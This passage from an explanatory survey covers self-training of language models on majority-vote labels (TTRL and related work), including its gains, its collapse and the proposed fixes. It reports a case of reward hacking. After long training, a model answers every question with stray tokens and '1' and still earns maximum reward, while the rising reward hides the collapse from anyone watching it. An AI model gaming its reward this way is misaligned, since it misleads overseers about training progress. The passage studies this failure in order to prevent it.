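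The model also seems to have become more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, while the range of puzzles it could solve barely changed. Over three rounds, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1% and its pass@32 went from 78.0% to 78.8%, as expected from sharpening. Unlike in Song and colleagues' experiments, pass@k didn't fall, perhaps because the voting threshold removed many doubtful solutions, or because 32 attempts are too few to reveal a loss of rare solutions.

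Gains on ordinary mathematics were smaller. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems about tables, while its GSM8K score stayed at about 89%. Doubling the training data helped little further and lowered the scores on two of the tests.

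The researchers suggest that the model couldn't reliably tell sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones on open-ended questions. They couldn't test this directly, because many of the questions have no answer that a program can check. The model also had less room to improve, since it started with much higher scores on these tests than on the puzzles.

### Reinforcement learning on majority votes

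Reinforcement learning can update the labels as the model changes. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, takes the most common answer as the label, and trains on 32 of the responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose by 212%, from 12.9% to about 40%. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 5%.

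Much of this improvement comes from raising single answers to the level a majority vote had already reached. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues compared a majority vote over 32 answers before and after similar test-time training. The vote improved noticeably, but the gain was limited. The trained model still takes less compute to use, because it no longer needs 32 attempts.

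The method also depends on what the model can already do, because a model that is nearly always wrong rarely produces a majority for the right answer. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 62.1% on one task, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on another.

### From improvement to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues also used majority votes for longer training on separate sets of problems. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and earned a reward for each answer that matched the majority answer for that problem. They tested the model on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

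At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with true answers, and its accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of the three training sets, it peaked as high as the model trained with true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 difficult problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's final performance. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the other model kept improving.

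After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few stray tokens followed by 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1. The correct answer is 8. The model still received the maximum reward, because the reward was for matching the majority answer and all its answers were the same. The training reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

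The two-question example treats each question separately and predicts a different favourite answer for each, so it can't explain this collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to a change in the model that is shared across questions. A change that improves the model's geometry earns rewards mainly on geometry problems, but one that makes a particular answer more likely everywhere can earn rewards on every problem, and each vote that answer wins reinforces it. In the paper's experiments, removing this shared direction of change eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

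This also explains why the number of problems matters. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, and once all its responses agreed, the reward provided no further training signal. With thousands of problems, the model keeps encountering ones on which its responses disagree, and giving every problem the same answer becomes an easier way to remove the disagreement than solving each one.

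Some training methods make a growing majority harder to reverse. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, subtracts the average reward for a question from each response's reward and divides by the spread. When responses are rewarded for matching the majority answer, and v is the majority's share of the vote, a response in the majority receives √((1 − v)/v) and any other response receives −√(v/(1 − v)). These values are 1 and −1 at v = 0.5, and 0.33 and −3 at v = 0.9. As *JURY-RL* (2026) points out, the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as agreement increases, so a rare right answer is penalized most when nearly all the other responses give the same wrong answer.

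Collapse is common but takes different forms. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority voting eventually failed for every model it tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when its own confidence was the reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, on a small test set, that a model sometimes began to miss questions its initial vote had answered correctly, and attributed this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

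Wrong votes don't always do much harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why training on votes can closely match training on true answers, and whether the errors in a batch of questions have something in common. Unrelated errors push the model in different directions and tend to cancel out, but a shared preference for one answer doesn't, which would explain how a model can learn well from many wrong votes and later collapse.

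### Fixes with and without outside evidence

Two of the three remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried were early stopping and fixed labels. Early stopping ends training when performance peaks. They could identify the peak from about 170 DAPO problems, 1% of the set, but needed the answers to those problems. The other remedy takes all the votes before training and keeps those labels fixed. Always answering 1 then earns little reward, because the labels differ across problems. Fixed labels required no answer key, made training much more stable, and gave results comparable to updating the labels, but any wrong votes remain in the labels throughout training.

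The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This didn't require true answers either, because the size of the majority was a good enough guide to which problems were easy. The model didn't collapse during three passes through the data, and it performed almost as well as a model trained with true answers on the full set. But nearly all its responses agreed from early on, so it had little left to learn, and the researchers accept that longer training might still cause a collapse.

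Later methods that add no outside evidence change how votes are counted or what the model learns from them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) weights votes by the model's confidence and holds separate votes in subgroups, so one wrong majority doesn't determine the label for every response. With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 52.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.1% for TTRL. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) blocks learning on the final answer's tokens, so the reward acts on the reasoning and can't directly make one answer more common. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to intervene before a wrong majority eliminates correct answers. It raised one model's average on four mathematics tests from 57.6% to 59.7%.

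These methods can prevent collapse or rescue a correct answer that still has some support, but they can't detect when the model is consistently and confidently wrong. Other methods therefore use outside evidence. In *JURY-RL*, voting selects a candidate answer, and a proof checker determines whether it earns the reward. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains true labels for some of the questions. In its experiments, using an answer key to remove questions with wrong labels substantially reduced collapse, showing that wrong votes cause much of the problem.

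*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool before settling the vote. With this check, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 48.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 45.9% for TTRL alone. The gain is no larger than that from confidence and subgroups, though the models and tests differ. The tool helped most on hard problems, where a vote is least reliable. It improved the score by 4.3% on the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems, where TTRL alone reached 47%, and by 0.2% on the easiest, where TTRL alone reached 95%.
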